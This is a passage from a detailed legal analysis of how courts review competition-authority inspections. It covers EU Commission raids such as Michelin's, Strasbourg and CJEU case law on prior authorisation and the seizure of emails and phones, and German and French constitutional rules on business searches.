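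The first decision survived despite the inspectors' misconduct during the first inspection, because a decision's legality depends on what the Commission knew and wrote when it adopted it. The second and third decisions did not survive, because the Commission had based them on what the inspectors found unlawfully. The Commission could have avoided the problem by including DUSS in the first decision, if the complaint gave it sufficient grounds. The rule is hard to enforce because a firm will seldom learn what officials discussed before they arrived.

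### Michelin and the earnings calls

On 10 January 2024 the Commission ordered an inspection at Michelin, which it suspected of coordinating the wholesale prices of new replacement tyres with other large manufacturers. It believed the companies might be doing this through public statements. A manager who tells investors that the company plans to raise its prices also informs its competitors, who can then raise theirs without a meeting.

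The Commission had picked out the tyre industry through routine market surveillance. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* describes how the Commission assembled transcripts of several hundred thousand earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors and analysts. It searched them for nearly 100 two-word terms about strategic decisions, such as "price discipline", and more than 400 about competitors' behaviour, such as "industry following". About half of the calls contained none of these terms. According to Goodwin, the large tyre manufacturers used them unusually often, ranking among the top five or ten in the whole collection.

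Officials then read the tyre companies' calls to see what the speakers had meant. They noted phrases such as "we want to send a signal" and remarks about how competitors ought to set prices. They also compared other industries and concluded that managers there did not normally talk this way. The first stage, as the law firms describe it, consisted largely of counting terms from a list, although Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust dawn raids* presents the method as artificial intelligence. The grounds for suspicion came from the officials' own reading.

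Michelin argued that it had made the remarks in reply to analysts' questions and under its duty to inform investors. The General Court held that neither reason exempts a company from competition law. Michelin also argued that the Commission could have sent a written request for information instead of inspecting. This was a reasonable point, since the suspicious statements were already public. The court replied that the company's internal drafts and discussions of them were not public, and that someone could have hidden or destroyed these after a warning.

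The court also approved the wording of the decision, including "and/or", "notably" and "at least". It remarked that the Commission had given dates for the suspected coordination without being obliged to. The Commission's only defeat resulted from these dates. The decision covered a main period and an earlier one, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest states that the Commission had sufficiently serious indicia only for the main period.

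The Commission had applied the same screening to both periods. According to Goodwin, it admitted at the hearing that it had found no statement from the earlier period that pointed to coordination, and it could not explain why. It relied instead on calls from the main period or just before it, in which managers looked back on how they had dealt with rising raw material costs. The court rejected this evidence because a remark about the past does not reveal to competitors what a company intends to charge in future. Such remarks might still have supported other evidence of an earlier agreement, but the Commission had none. The screening also counted against the Commission, since it had found many suspicious statements in the main period and none in the earlier one.

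The court annulled the decision for the earlier period, and the Commission may not use the evidence it seized about that period (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, 2025). The same article gives 16 January 2019 as the dividing date, but Rubber Journal Asia's *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids* reports that the court did not specify the period, and Goodwin also describes the dates as undisclosed. The Commission probably cannot use *Dow Benelux* to get around the annulment, because its inspectors were deliberately looking for this evidence.

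Michelin had asked the court to annul the whole inspection and order the return of all the seized documents, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-188/24* (2024). The court refused to go that far, so the Commission kept the evidence about the main period. Michelin nevertheless welcomed the judgment and did not intend to appeal, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). The division between periods may be hard to apply, for instance to an email from the main period that discusses earlier prices.

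Symrise had lost a similar argument about the period of the suspected conduct ten weeks earlier. The Commission's decision described conduct since 2016, but the earliest date in the documents that Symrise saw was in the second half of 2018. The General Court answered briefly that the Commission did not have to state a period at all. The two judgments are hard to reconcile on this point. The best explanation is that Symrise mainly complained about the decision's wording, while Michelin argued that the Commission had no evidence for a distinct period and got it to admit this at the hearing.

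The contrast could tempt the Commission to leave dates out of future decisions. In principle, omitting them should not help, because the *Michelin* judgment also says that a decision may not extend the search beyond what the indicia support. Freshfields' *No safe harbour* similarly concludes that the Commission may not extrapolate freely from one period to another. But a firm would still have less to challenge in a decision without dates.

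### How far the threshold restrains the Commission

Without an official count of challenges and annulments, the nearest substitute is Goodwin's list of cases about inspection decisions. It contains Nexans, Deutsche Bahn, České dráhy, Alcogroup, Casino, Symrise and Red Bull, but the Red Bull entry is a separate dispute about costs. The list covers eight companies if we replace that entry with Red Bull's challenge to the inspection itself and add Michelin. Five won at least a partial annulment, and Alcogroup, Symrise and Red Bull lost.

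The success rate of five in eight is probably too high, and would be remarkable for lawsuits against the Commission. Lawyers remember the cases that changed something, and Goodwin says that companies have lost more often than not, though that includes challenges to requests for information. The list leaves out France Télécom and Orange, which both failed to overturn inspection decisions, and the older defeats of Panasonic, Hoechst and Dow. With these five added, companies won something in five of thirteen cases. All five successes came in 2012 or later, so the courts seem to examine the Commission's grounds more closely than they once did.

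Most of the companies' victories were limited. Nexans, České dráhy and Michelin each had a part of the decision annulled for which the Commission had little or no evidence, but the Commission kept the part it cared about most. In April 2014, for example, it fined Nexans about €70 million for its part in a cartel in underground and submarine high-voltage cables, the products for which the General Court had upheld the inspection. Only the French supermarkets had the original inspection decisions annulled in full, because of the missing recordings.

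These figures cannot measure the threshold's effect on inspections the Commission never ordered. Its officials know a court may later read their evidence, so they may drop weak cases or narrow a decision before adopting it. The supermarket judgment gave them a clear reason to keep better records. Still, a firm gets a court's ruling only long after the search. Michelin waited almost eighteen months from the start of its inspection, and by then the Commission had copied the contents of Michelin employees' laptops and phones.

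## Whether a judge must approve the inspection beforehand

Michelin and Symrise could contest their inspections only after the Commission had carried them out. Police who want to search a house usually need a judge's approval first, and companies have argued since *Hoechst* that the same should apply to their offices. The European courts have not accepted this argument, and allow an authority to inspect business premises on its own decision if a court can properly examine the inspection afterwards. Most of the litigation since 2014 has been about what counts as a proper examination.

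### What each design protects and costs

Under prior judicial authorisation, the authority shows a judge its grounds for suspicion, and the judge can refuse the inspection or narrow it. The firm does not take part, because a hearing would warn it. Under after-the-fact review, the authority orders the inspection itself, and the firm can then challenge it in court.

| | Judge's approval beforehand | Court review afterwards |
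|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | The authority must prepare an application and wait for an answer | The authority can start as soon as it has made its decision |
| **Secrecy** | A judge and court staff learn of the plan | Nobody outside the authority has to know |
| **Independence** | An outsider decides whether the search takes place, but hears only the authority | The authority decides for itself, and an outsider later hears both sides |
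| **What the judge can examine** | The suspicion and the planned scope of the search | The suspicion, the scope, and what the inspectors did and copied |
| **Undoing harm** | The judge can prevent an unjustified search | The court can annul the decision, exclude evidence or award compensation, but officials have already read the files |

The best argument for a warrant (last row) is that officials who have read a trade secret or a private message cannot forget it, even if a court later forbids them to use it. Requiring a warrant sacrifices less speed and secrecy than one might expect, since judges routinely approve secret searches in criminal cases.

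A warrant has a different weakness, because the judge depends on the authority's account. A judge deciding before a raid cannot hear the firm's objections to the evidence, whereas the General Court heard Symrise's afterwards. The judge also cannot know how the inspectors will behave once inside.

A country can require a warrant beforehand and also allow court review afterwards, but introducing the warrant may weaken the review. Romania began requiring a judge's approval for competition inspections in 2014. In 2016 its High Court held that a company could complain about the conduct of such an inspection only when challenging the competition authority's final decision, as the European Court of Human Rights records in *BRD – Groupe Société Générale S.A. v. Romania*.

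### How the Strasbourg court came to accept later review

The European Court of Human Rights was strict at first. In 1993 it found violations of Article 8 in three French cases, *Funke*, *Crémieux* and *Miailhe*, above all because no judge had approved the searches. It also called the legal limits on the officials "too lax and full of loopholes". It later accepted, for example in *Smirnov v. Russia* (2007), that court review after a search could partly make up for a missing warrant. In the French tax case *Ravon* (2008), it found that there must be an effective way to challenge a search afterwards, even if there was a warrant.

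*Delta Pekárny v. the Czech Republic* (2014) applied this approach to competition inspections. Czech competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a warrant and fined it for refusing to let them see some of its documents. The company challenged the fine in court, and later the finding that it had taken part in a cartel. But the Czech courts never examined why the authority considered the inspection necessary, how long it lasted or how far it went. Czech law also had no rules on destroying copies made during an inspection that turned out to be unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

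According to the summary of *Delta Pekárny* in the European Court of Human Rights' *BRD* judgment, the firm must be able to obtain effective review, "in fact and in law", of both the inspection and the way officials conducted it. If the search was irregular, the firm must also receive adequate redress. The words "in fact" matter because a court that checks only whether the proper official signed the order would miss an inspection ordered without factual grounds.

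In *UAB Kesko Senukai Lithuania v. Lithuania* (2023), the Lithuanian competition authority had obtained a court's approval before it inspected a home-improvement retailer and copied a large amount of data. The company complained that the officials had taken material unrelated to the investigation. The Lithuanian courts refused to consider the complaint because they regarded the officials' actions as preparatory steps with no legal consequences of their own. The European Court of Human Rights again found a violation. The approving court could not have known what the officials would copy, and no court reviewed the copying afterwards.

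### The Romanian bank that won and lost

*BRD*, decided on 18 March 2025, concerned two separate investigations at the same bank in Bucharest, one by the competition authority and the other by criminal prosecutors.

On 29 October 2008 the Romanian Competition Council opened an investigation, after the press reported statements by central bank officials about a secret agreement among banks to raise the interest rates on loans to each other. The Council relied on an internal report that named no particular bank. The next day its president ordered an inspection of the bank BRD without asking a judge for approval. Four inspectors arrived at 10.15 a.m., waited for the head of the legal department, searched from 1 p.m. until 9.30 p.m. and took copies of 32 emails.

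BRD went to court in January 2009, complaining that the inspectors had no warrant and that the orders they carried were too vague to limit them. The Bucharest Court of Appeal rejected the case and held that complaints about the inspectors' conduct belonged in a challenge to the Competition Council's final decision. On appeal, the High Court did examine whether the inspection had been proportionate, but it ruled against BRD in April 2013. Seven weeks later, BRD learned that the Council had closed its investigation of the bank without finding an infringement.

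The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in this inspection. It admitted that the orders described the suspicion only briefly and did not define the precise scope of the search. But the inspectors had explained the scope orally, worked only in the presence of the bank's representatives, and listed every document they viewed or copied. The court contrasted the 32 emails with cases of "massive and indiscriminate" copying, and cited *Kesko Senukai* for comparison. It also found that the High Court had reviewed the authority's investigation file and given sufficient reasons for its ruling.

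The European Court of Human Rights was lenient towards Romania here. An oral explanation is harder to verify years later than a written order. The High Court's ruling also came almost four and a half years after the search, and the European Court did not hold that delay against Romania. If BRD had received only the first judgment, from the Bucharest Court of Appeal, the result might well have been different.

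BRD also complained that the inspectors had taken confidential and irrelevant documents, but the court refused to consider this because the bank had not used all its remedies in Romania. The bank's representatives had signed the inspection report without objection. Firms therefore have good reason to object during the inspection and to pursue the same objection through every national court.

The violation concerned a criminal investigation into fraud and forgery by BRD's employees. On 13 January 2014 prosecutors seized two of the bank's computers on a prosecutor's order, and two weeks later officials searched them with a judge's authorisation. BRD complained about the seizure to a more senior prosecutor, who checked only that the order complied with the law in general and did not answer the bank's specific points.

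BRD could not take the matter to court under the criminal procedure code then in force. A new code allowed this from February 2014, but only for new measures and only if the complaint was made within three days. A trial court might have examined the seizure eventually, but the investigation was still pending several years later. The European Court of Human Rights held that nobody had meaningfully examined whether the seizure and the electronic searches were proportionate. It awarded BRD €2,600 in damages and €10,000 in costs.

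The competition inspection was lawful without a judge's prior approval, but the computer searches violated Article 8 even though a judge had approved them. The court based its finding of a violation mainly on the lack of any later review and the length of the criminal investigation. The number of documents may also have contributed, since two whole computers contain far more than 32 emails.

### Phones, the police and the *Landeck* judgment

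The EU's General Court held in *Deutsche Bahn* (2013) that the European Commission needs no prior warrant to inspect business premises. A later case about the police put this approach in doubt.

On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* that the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent body to access personal data on a phone in a criminal investigation. The only exception is for special circumstances, according to *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025), a note by the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The Austrian police in *Landeck* had seized the phone of a man due to receive a parcel containing 85 grams of cannabis. They tried to unlock it without approval from a prosecutor or a court, but failed.

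Work emails contain personal data too, so companies could argue that competition inspectors should need the same authorisation. The Court of Justice was already considering *Imagens Médicas Integradas*, the Portuguese case about emails, and had planned to decide it without a hearing. After *Landeck*, it took the exceptional step of reopening the oral procedure and referred the case to its Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases (Van Bael & Bellis, *VBB on Competition Law*, 2026).

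Advocate General Medina gave a second opinion in the case on 23 October 2025. According to eucrim's *AG Medina*, she distinguished *Landeck* because it concerned unrestricted access to the data on a private phone in a criminal investigation. She concluded in the *Advocate General's Opinion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) that data protection did not require a judge's prior approval in competition investigations. She also insisted on safeguards and on court review afterwards.

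### What the Court of Justice decided in *Imagens Médicas*

The judgment of 16 July 2026 arose from three Portuguese investigations. The Court of Justice of the European Union says they concerned the prices of remote radiology services for public hospitals, the prices of Covid-19 tests, and a possible abuse of dominance in payment processing. The inspections took place between January 2021 and March 2022, according to the law firm Beale & Co.

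Portuguese law requires a court to approve inspections of homes, banks, law firms and medical practices, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *CJEU confirms competition authorities’ information-gathering powers*. For other business premises, the public prosecutor's approval is enough. The prosecutor's warrants in these cases allowed inspectors to seize any document, on any medium, that related directly or indirectly to the suspected practices, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies the conditions for seizure of business emails during competition inspections*. But the warrants for two of the companies excluded documents in places used for healthcare or for storing confidential medical records.

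The Portuguese competition court asked the Court of Justice three questions:

1. **Are business emails "communications" under Article 7 of the Charter?** Yes, regardless of whether someone has read or deleted the email or the employer has forbidden private use of the system.
2. **Does Article 7 prevent a competition authority from seizing them?** It does not in principle, even if no court has approved the seizure beforehand. The Court reached the same answer under Article 8 of the Charter, which protects personal data.
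3. **Is it a problem that a public prosecutor gave the approval?** The prosecutor's approval may help to limit the scope and length of the inspection, but it does not replace full review by a court afterwards.

The Court did not require a judge's prior approval, partly because there were limits on what the Portuguese authority could read and use. It also saw no less intrusive alternative to seizing emails that would work as well, and it pointed out that EU competition legislation does not require prior judicial authorisation for inspections of business premises. This last argument is weak on its own, because the Charter ranks above ordinary legislation and could require more. Macfarlanes raises a more practical consideration, that requiring prior approval would have contradicted longstanding practice in many member states.

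The permission comes with conditions. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026), national law must set a strict framework for the authority's powers and provide adequate safeguards against abuse. Van Bael & Bellis describe the safeguards that the Court had in mind:

- The authority needs a reasoned inspection decision based on a reasonable suspicion.
- Its forensic searches must use keywords that it has defined in relation to the subject of the investigation.
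- It must keep the seized data secure, intact and confidential.
- A court must be able to examine both the legality and the necessity of the inspection and the seizure.
- The people whose data the authority took must have access to that review and be able to obtain redress. The court must also be able to decide whether the evidence is admissible.

The last condition goes further than much of the earlier case law, in which the company brought the complaint. An employee's interests may differ from the employer's. For example, a company seeking leniency may willingly hand over a manager's messages. But an employee can use this right only if somebody tells them what the authority has copied.

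The Court still applied the reasoning of *Landeck* to competition authorities when it required prior review of their access to devices that hold both work and private data. It referred specifically to devices that belong to managers and employees. Inspectors may have to seal such a device until the review is complete. The difference between the two cases therefore depends less on whether the investigators are police or competition officials than on how much of a person's private life the data can expose.

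Phones that the company owns but an employee also uses privately are a harder case. Van Bael & Bellis assume that the rule for work emails applies to them, so court review after the inspection would be enough. This fits the Court's references to devices "belonging to" employees. But the Court was concerned about how much a device with mixed use reveals, and a company phone full of family photographs reveals as much as an employee's own phone with the same contents.

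The legal status of the rule on personal devices is also slightly uncertain. Nobody had asked the Court about such devices, and the rule appears in the Court's reasoning but not in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment. Macfarlanes still expect later judgments to follow it, because the Grand Chamber stated it clearly.

The Court required prior review of access to the data, and inspectors can access a phone's data without taking the phone away. The Commission may therefore have to change its practice, although Van Bael & Bellis think it will not, since it does not usually seize devices. The judgment directly concerned national authorities, so a firm or an employee will probably have to bring a separate case against the Commission to test this.

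### How a firm can challenge a Commission inspection

Only the EU courts can rule on whether a Commission inspection decision is lawful. A national judge may be asked to authorise force if the firm resists, but cannot annul the decision. How the firm can bring a case before the EU courts depends on what it is complaining about.

| The firm's complaint | Route | When the firm can use it |
|---|---|---|
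| The Commission lacked sufficient grounds, or its inspection decision was too vague or too broad | Action for annulment of the inspection decision | Within two months of notification, plus ten days for distance |
| The Commission refused to treat a document as confidential or to protect an employee's private data | Action for annulment of that refusal | Within the same period, counted from the refusal |
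| The inspectors went beyond the limits of the inspection decision | Action for annulment of the Commission's final decision | After the investigation ends with such a decision |
| The inspection unlawfully caused damage | Action for compensation | Within five years of the damage, even without a final decision |

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the two-month deadline for challenging the decision in court. The two months start when the inspectors hand over the decision, so a firm has to prepare its case while the Commission is still studying the copied data. If the firm wins, the court can annul the inspection decision and the measures that the Commission based on it.

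Suing does not stop the inspection. Under Article 278 of the same treaty, the firm can ask the court for interim relief, a temporary suspension of the Commission's decision. It must show that it has a plausible case and that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Interim relief is of little use against the search itself, because the firm gets no warning, but it may be more useful afterwards, for example to keep the Commission from reading disputed files it has copied but not yet opened.

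The French supermarket groups argued that these routes were inadequate because none of them dealt specifically with how inspectors behave. The General Court rejected this in October 2020. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *BRD*, the General Court used four conditions taken from Strasbourg's case law:

- **Effectiveness:** a court must be able to review the measure both in fact and in law.
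- **Efficiency:** the remedy must either prevent an irregular search or provide appropriate redress after one.
- **Certainty:** the firm must be sure that it can use the remedy.
- **Reasonable time:** the review must not take too long.

The General Court then held that a system of remedies can be adequate as a whole even if it does not meet every condition. It accepted that challenging the final decision would not be enough for a firm if inspectors had improperly accessed its confidential documents. But the firm could also contest a refusal to protect the documents, ask for interim relief or claim compensation.

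In principle, this covers most complaints. The biggest gap is misconduct that does not lead to a separate refusal by the Commission, such as a search that strays from its subject. A firm may have to wait years to raise it, and if the Commission drops the investigation, there will be no final decision to challenge. Compensation is then the main remedy left, and the firm must prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, actual damage and a causal link between them. The damage may be hard to quantify if, for example, officials read the firm's files without good reason.

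The supermarkets' case also shows how slow the best route can be, since they won completely only on appeal, six years after the inspections.

### A checklist for later review

The judgments from Strasbourg and Luxembourg suggest the following tests. The courts weigh most of them together, so a shortcoming on one point does not always make an inspection unlawful.

- **Is the reviewer a court?** A more senior prosecutor was not enough in *BRD*. In *Imagens Médicas*, even an independent prosecutor's prior approval did not remove the need for a court afterwards, as Freshfields' *Beyond or within reach* (2026) stresses.
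- **Can the court examine the facts?** It must be able to judge whether the authority had good reason to inspect, which in practice means seeing the authority's file.
- **Can it examine what the inspectors did?** This includes how long they stayed, how widely they searched and what they copied.
- **Is the review certain to happen if the firm asks for it?** It should not depend on whether the authority eventually adopts a decision or a prosecutor brings the case to trial.
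- **Does it come within a reasonable time?** The courts have not fixed a maximum.
- **Can the people whose data officials took use it as well?** A right that belongs only to the company does not satisfy *Imagens Médicas*.
- **Can the court provide a real remedy?** Depending on the case, this may be annulment, the return or deletion of copies, exclusion of evidence, or compensation.
- **Did the law limit the search in the first place?** Without a stated subject and a record of what the inspectors took, a court has little to compare their conduct with.
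- **Did the inspectors want data from an employee's own phone or computer?** If access would seriously intrude on that person's private life, review afterwards is not enough, and a court or an independent body must approve it first.

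## Constitutional limits in Germany and France

The European courts set a minimum level of protection, and a national constitution may require more. In both Germany and France, competition officials normally need a judge's order to search a company's offices. But for more limited purposes, both countries let officials enter business premises without an order, so a firm's protection depends heavily on how the law distinguishes entering from searching.

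### Germany: entering an office and searching it

Article 13 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes the home inviolable. Only a judge may order a search, except in urgent cases, when another authority may do so if a statute allows it. Other intrusions are generally allowed only to prevent a danger to the public or to someone's life, or under a statute aimed at an urgent threat to public safety, such as an epidemic.

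Article 13 of Germany's Basic Law protects the home but doesn't mention offices or workshops. On 13 October 1971, the Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews German laws and official acts against the Basic Law, held that the word "home" includes business premises (BVerfGE 32, 54). The case concerned a dry-cleaning business and a law that let the chamber of crafts, which registers and supervises skilled trades, enter and inspect workshops.

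This created a difficulty, because health and labour inspectors regularly visit businesses where nobody suspects an urgent danger. A literal reading of Article 13 would have made most of these visits unconstitutional. The Court therefore held that routine entry does not count as an intrusion in the sense of Article 13, since businesses are more open to outsiders than homes are. It set four conditions instead:

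- A specific statute must authorise the entry.
- The entry must serve a legitimate purpose and be necessary for it.
- The statute must make clear why officials may enter, what they may inspect and how far the inspection may go.
- Officials may come only when the premises are normally open for business or work.

The reasoning is somewhat artificial, since an official who enters a protected space against the owner's will plainly intrudes on it. The conditions still give the owner real protection, and they don't require the authority to suspect anyone.

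In Germany, a judge must order any search of business premises. German courts define a search as deliberately looking for people, things or facts that the occupier would not disclose voluntarily. Going through a workshop's cabinets for hidden price lists is therefore a search, while looking at its machines is a routine visit.

The authority's purpose matters too. In *1 BvR 2138/05*, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered the same kind of visit by a chamber of crafts. If the chamber already has concrete signs that someone is running a trade illegally, the visit is probably at least partly meant to investigate an offence, and the stricter rule for searches applies. Since 2004, the crafts law has also expressly prohibited using findings from routine visits to prosecute offences. German officials may therefore need a judge's order precisely because they have grounds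 for suspicion. A person under suspicion has more to lose from the visit, and without the rule an authority could avoid the judge by calling every search a routine check.

Officials may search without a judge's order if waiting for one would endanger the evidence. In February 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this exception narrowly. Officials must rely on specific facts, not speculation, and the courts must make sure a judge can be reached. Competition authorities plan surprise inspections well in advance, so they can rarely claim urgency at the start. They are more likely to need the exception if a search reveals a second office they didn't know about.

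The German Competition Act uses the same distinction. Under Section 59a, the competition authority may examine business records during normal business hours, and the firm must produce them and let the officials in. Under Section 59b, a search requires an order from a local court judge, and the authority must have reason to believe that the records are there. In urgent cases officials may search without an order during business hours, but they must write down the facts that made the case urgent. When seeking a fine, the authority can also rely on the search rules of criminal procedure, which likewise require a judge's order.

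### The Jones Day search

The Federal Constitutional Court's 2018 decisions on a search of the American law firm Jones Day show that these rights do little for someone who cannot invoke them. The court's *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm in connection* (2018) explains that Volkswagen hired Jones Day in September 2015, when the American authorities were investigating the car maker for manipulating diesel emissions. The firm's lawyers reviewed documents and interviewed staff throughout the Volkswagen group.

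Munich prosecutors were investigating suspected fraud involving engines made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. A judge authorised a search of Jones Day's Munich office on 6 March 2017, and nine days later officials secured many files and a large amount of data from the internal investigation. Volkswagen, Jones Day and three of its lawyers brought five constitutional complaints. The Court announced on 6 July 2018 that it had accepted none of them for decision.

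| Who complained | Inviolability of the premises (Article 13) | Right to control one's own data |
|---|---|---|
| **Volkswagen** | Could not invoke it, because officials had searched its lawyers' office and not its own | Could invoke it, but the interference was justified |
| **Jones Day** | Could not invoke it, because it had not shown that it was based in Germany or elsewhere in the EU | Could not invoke it, for the same reason |
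| **Three of its lawyers** | Could not invoke it as individuals, because the right belongs to the firm that uses the office | Did not show what the data would reveal about them personally |

The Basic Law extends fundamental rights only to domestic legal persons, and the Court treats companies based elsewhere in the EU as domestic. Jones Day did not qualify because it was a partnership under Ohio law and had not shown that its Munich office made most of its management decisions. The lawyers might have done better if they had argued that their rooms were also personal retreats, but they relied only on their profession.

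As a result, the Court never examined whether the search had respected Article 13. Each refusal is defensible on its own, but together they left nobody in this case able to bring that complaint, although a law firm based in Germany could have done so.

Volkswagen also argued that German criminal procedure protected the documents from seizure because they came from its lawyers. The lower courts had limited this protection to clients who are accused of an offence in the same investigation or who objectively face a future one, so Volkswagen's fear of prosecution was not enough. The company was under investigation in Braunschweig, but for separate offences, and Audi was not Jones Day's client. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the lower courts' reading because companies could otherwise hide evidence by moving it to their lawyers' offices.

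The only objection to succeed was made in the lower courts and concerned data that officials had accessed on servers in Belgium during the search. The law firm White & Case's *Federal Constitutional Court draws formal limits to the prohibition of* reports that seizing this data was unlawful because Germany had not formally requested judicial assistance.

### France: the judge as guardian of the home

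France reached a similar rule through a dispute about tax. In December 1983, members of parliament asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, to examine the 1984 budget law. Article 89 of that law let tax officials, accompanied by a police officer, search premises and seize evidence of tax offences. A judge had to authorise the search, but the members objected that officials could search without any sign of an offence.

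In *Décision n° 83-164 DC du 29 décembre 1983* (1983), France's Constitutional Council agreed that fighting tax fraud could justify searches of private premises. But Article 66 of the French constitution makes the courts responsible for protecting individual liberty, which according to the Council includes the inviolability of the home. The Council struck down Article 89 of the law under review, even though it required a judge's order. The article did not make clear which offences officials could look for. It also did not explicitly require the judge to check whether a request was well founded, or explain how the judge could intervene during the search. And it required a special authorisation only for premises used exclusively as homes, so a judge might have given officials a general authorisation for offices.

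That last objection mattered to companies because it meant a judge had to consider each search of business premises too. Parliament adopted a new version of the tax law a year later. Competition inspectors nevertheless kept using the ordinance of 1945, which required no judge, and carried out the *Colas Est* raids under it almost two years after the Council's decision. At that time the Council normally reviewed new statutes before they took effect, so the decision did not remove older laws. Since 2010, a party to a lawsuit has been able to challenge an existing statute through a "priority question of constitutionality".

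The liberty and custody judge, an office that France created in 2000, now authorises competition searches. This judge also decides whether criminal suspects must await trial in prison.

### Simple visits and searches in French competition law

French competition officials have two ways of entering business premises. Article L. 450-3 of the Commercial Code covers simple visits, which need a judge's authorisation only if the premises are also a home and the occupant objects. According to French Business Law's *Article L450-3 of the French Commercial code*, officials may enter between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and at other times if the premises are open to the public or work is going on. They can demand business documents, software, stored data and the means of decrypting it. The article doesn't require them to suspect an infringement.

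Article L. 450-3 lets officials demand documents and obtain copies, but not search for documents or seize them. It is useful when an authority knows which documents it wants and expects the company to hand them over. In April 2018 the French news site Mediapart reported that the electrical equipment maker Legrand was controlling the prices its distributor Rexel charged customers. The Paris court of appeal's *Arrêt RG n° 25/02338* (2025) recounts that the French competition authority opened an inquiry under the article and heard two witnesses. Legrand was eventually fined €43 million.

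Officials who want to search for documents themselves need a reasoned order from the liberty and custody judge under Article L. 450-4. The judge must check that the request is well founded. If the suspected infringement is still going on, the authority only has to present signs from which the judge can presume it exists. A police officer attends the search and keeps the judge informed, and the judge can stop it at any time. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026), the French competition authority, reported carrying out such a search on 17 February at a company in the passenger transport sector.

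The judge's supervision during the search is limited because the inspected firm has no right to contact the judge directly. According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled on 9 March 2016 that a search remains valid even if the judge refuses to consider problems that the inspected firm raises during it. The inspected firm has to rely on the police officer to pass on its objections, or wait to raise them on appeal.

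### How *Ravon* led to an appeal

Until 2008, French law offered no full appeal after a competition or tax search. A firm could challenge the judge's order only before the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, not the facts. In competition cases, from May 2001, a firm could also complain to the authorising judge about how officials had conducted the search, even after it had ended. In tax cases, the judge could hear such complaints only during the search.

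In *Ravon v. France*, a case about tax searches, the European Court of Human Rights held on 21 February 2008 that France had violated the right to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge's prior approval of the searches was not enough, because the people concerned had no access to a court that could examine both the facts and the law.

France quickly changed its law, first for tax searches in August 2008 and then for competition searches in an ordinance of 13 November. A firm can now appeal against the judge's order to the first president of the regional court of appeal, according to French Business Law's *Article L450-4 of the French Commercial code*, and can also ask the first president to review how officials carried out the search. The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) considered the revised tax procedure in *Décision n° 2010-19/27 QPC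 du 30 juillet 2010* (2010). The complainants argued that the procedure violated the inviolability of the home and the right to an effective remedy, among other things, but the Council upheld the permanent rules, according to its commentary on the decision.

The 2008 ordinance also covered firms that officials had already searched. If the competition authority had fined such a firm, the firm could contest the search order in its appeal against the fine. The railway builders Colas Rail and Vecchietti used this rule to contest an order from June 2004, according to a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2019).

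The European Court of Human Rights found this transitional solution inadequate in two competition cases in December 2010, *Canal Plus* and *Primagaz*. A firm could get a review only by appealing the authority's eventual decision, so it might wait for years or never get one. By then, France had already created a proper appeal for new searches in response to *Ravon*. The 2010 judgments showed that the appeal must not depend on how the investigation ends. In *Vinci*, a later case about lawyers' letters, the court looked at how thorough the review was in practice.

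### Searches and seizures that the appeal misses

In April 2026 the Constitutional Council found a similar gap in French criminal procedure. Legrand, joined by Rexel and the electrical companies Schneider Electric and Sonepar, complained about searches that an investigating judge can order in a criminal case. Officials can search wherever they may find useful objects or computer data, and they can seize the data by copying it. The Competition Authority can later use the seized documents against companies that were never suspects in that case.

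The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-1190 QPC du 10 avril 2026* (2026) held that the rules had violated the right to an effective remedy until 24 March 2019. Until then, a person who was neither a party nor an assisted witness (a status between witness and suspect) could not ask a court to annul the search. A reform that took effect on 25 March 2019 allowed people who had been searched but not prosecuted to apply to the liberty and custody judge.

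The Council agreed with the companies about the old law but refused to let anyone use the ruling to challenge earlier searches. The rules applied to every search by an investigating judge, and reopening them all would have had "manifestly excessive" consequences. This is understandable, but the companies still had no remedy for the violation they had proved. The Council also did not consider how much data officials may copy. In a tax case, it had already approved the seizure of documents that are "accessible or available" from the premises, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-980 QPC du 11 mars 2022* (2022).

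Another gap concerns documents that a firm promises to hand over later. Officials may ask for such a promise during a search if they cannot take something immediately or choose not to. According to the law firm Vogel & Vogel (2026), the Court of Cassation has ruled that the later handover is not part of the search, even if the search record contains the promise. The first president therefore cannot annul the handover in the special appeal.

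A company tried to challenge this interpretation before the Constitutional Council. On 7 January 2025 the Cour de cassation (2025) refused to refer the question to the Council because the company had submitted it too late, so the constitutional issue remained open. The company's argument is strong, because a promise made in front of inspectors is hardly voluntary and the documents may include confidential letters from the company's lawyers.

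### The two systems compared

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| **Who authorises a search?** | A judge of the local court, except in urgent cases | The liberty and custody judge |
| **What must the authority show?** | In a case about fines, facts that justify suspecting an offence, and that the search is proportionate | That its request is well founded, with signs of the suspected infringement |
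| **How can the firm appeal?** | To the regional court, and then to the Federal Constitutional Court if its fundamental rights are at stake | To the first president of the court of appeal, and then to the Court of Cassation on points of law |
| **May officials inspect without suspicion?** | Yes, for routine entry under a specific statute, but they may not search | Yes, for a simple visit under Article L. 450-3, but they may not search |

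Germany is stricter than France about the purpose of a visit, because concrete suspicion can turn what looks like a routine check into a search. French officials may use a simple visit to investigate a suspected infringement, as long as they rely on the firm to hand over the documents.

### What this means for the Commission

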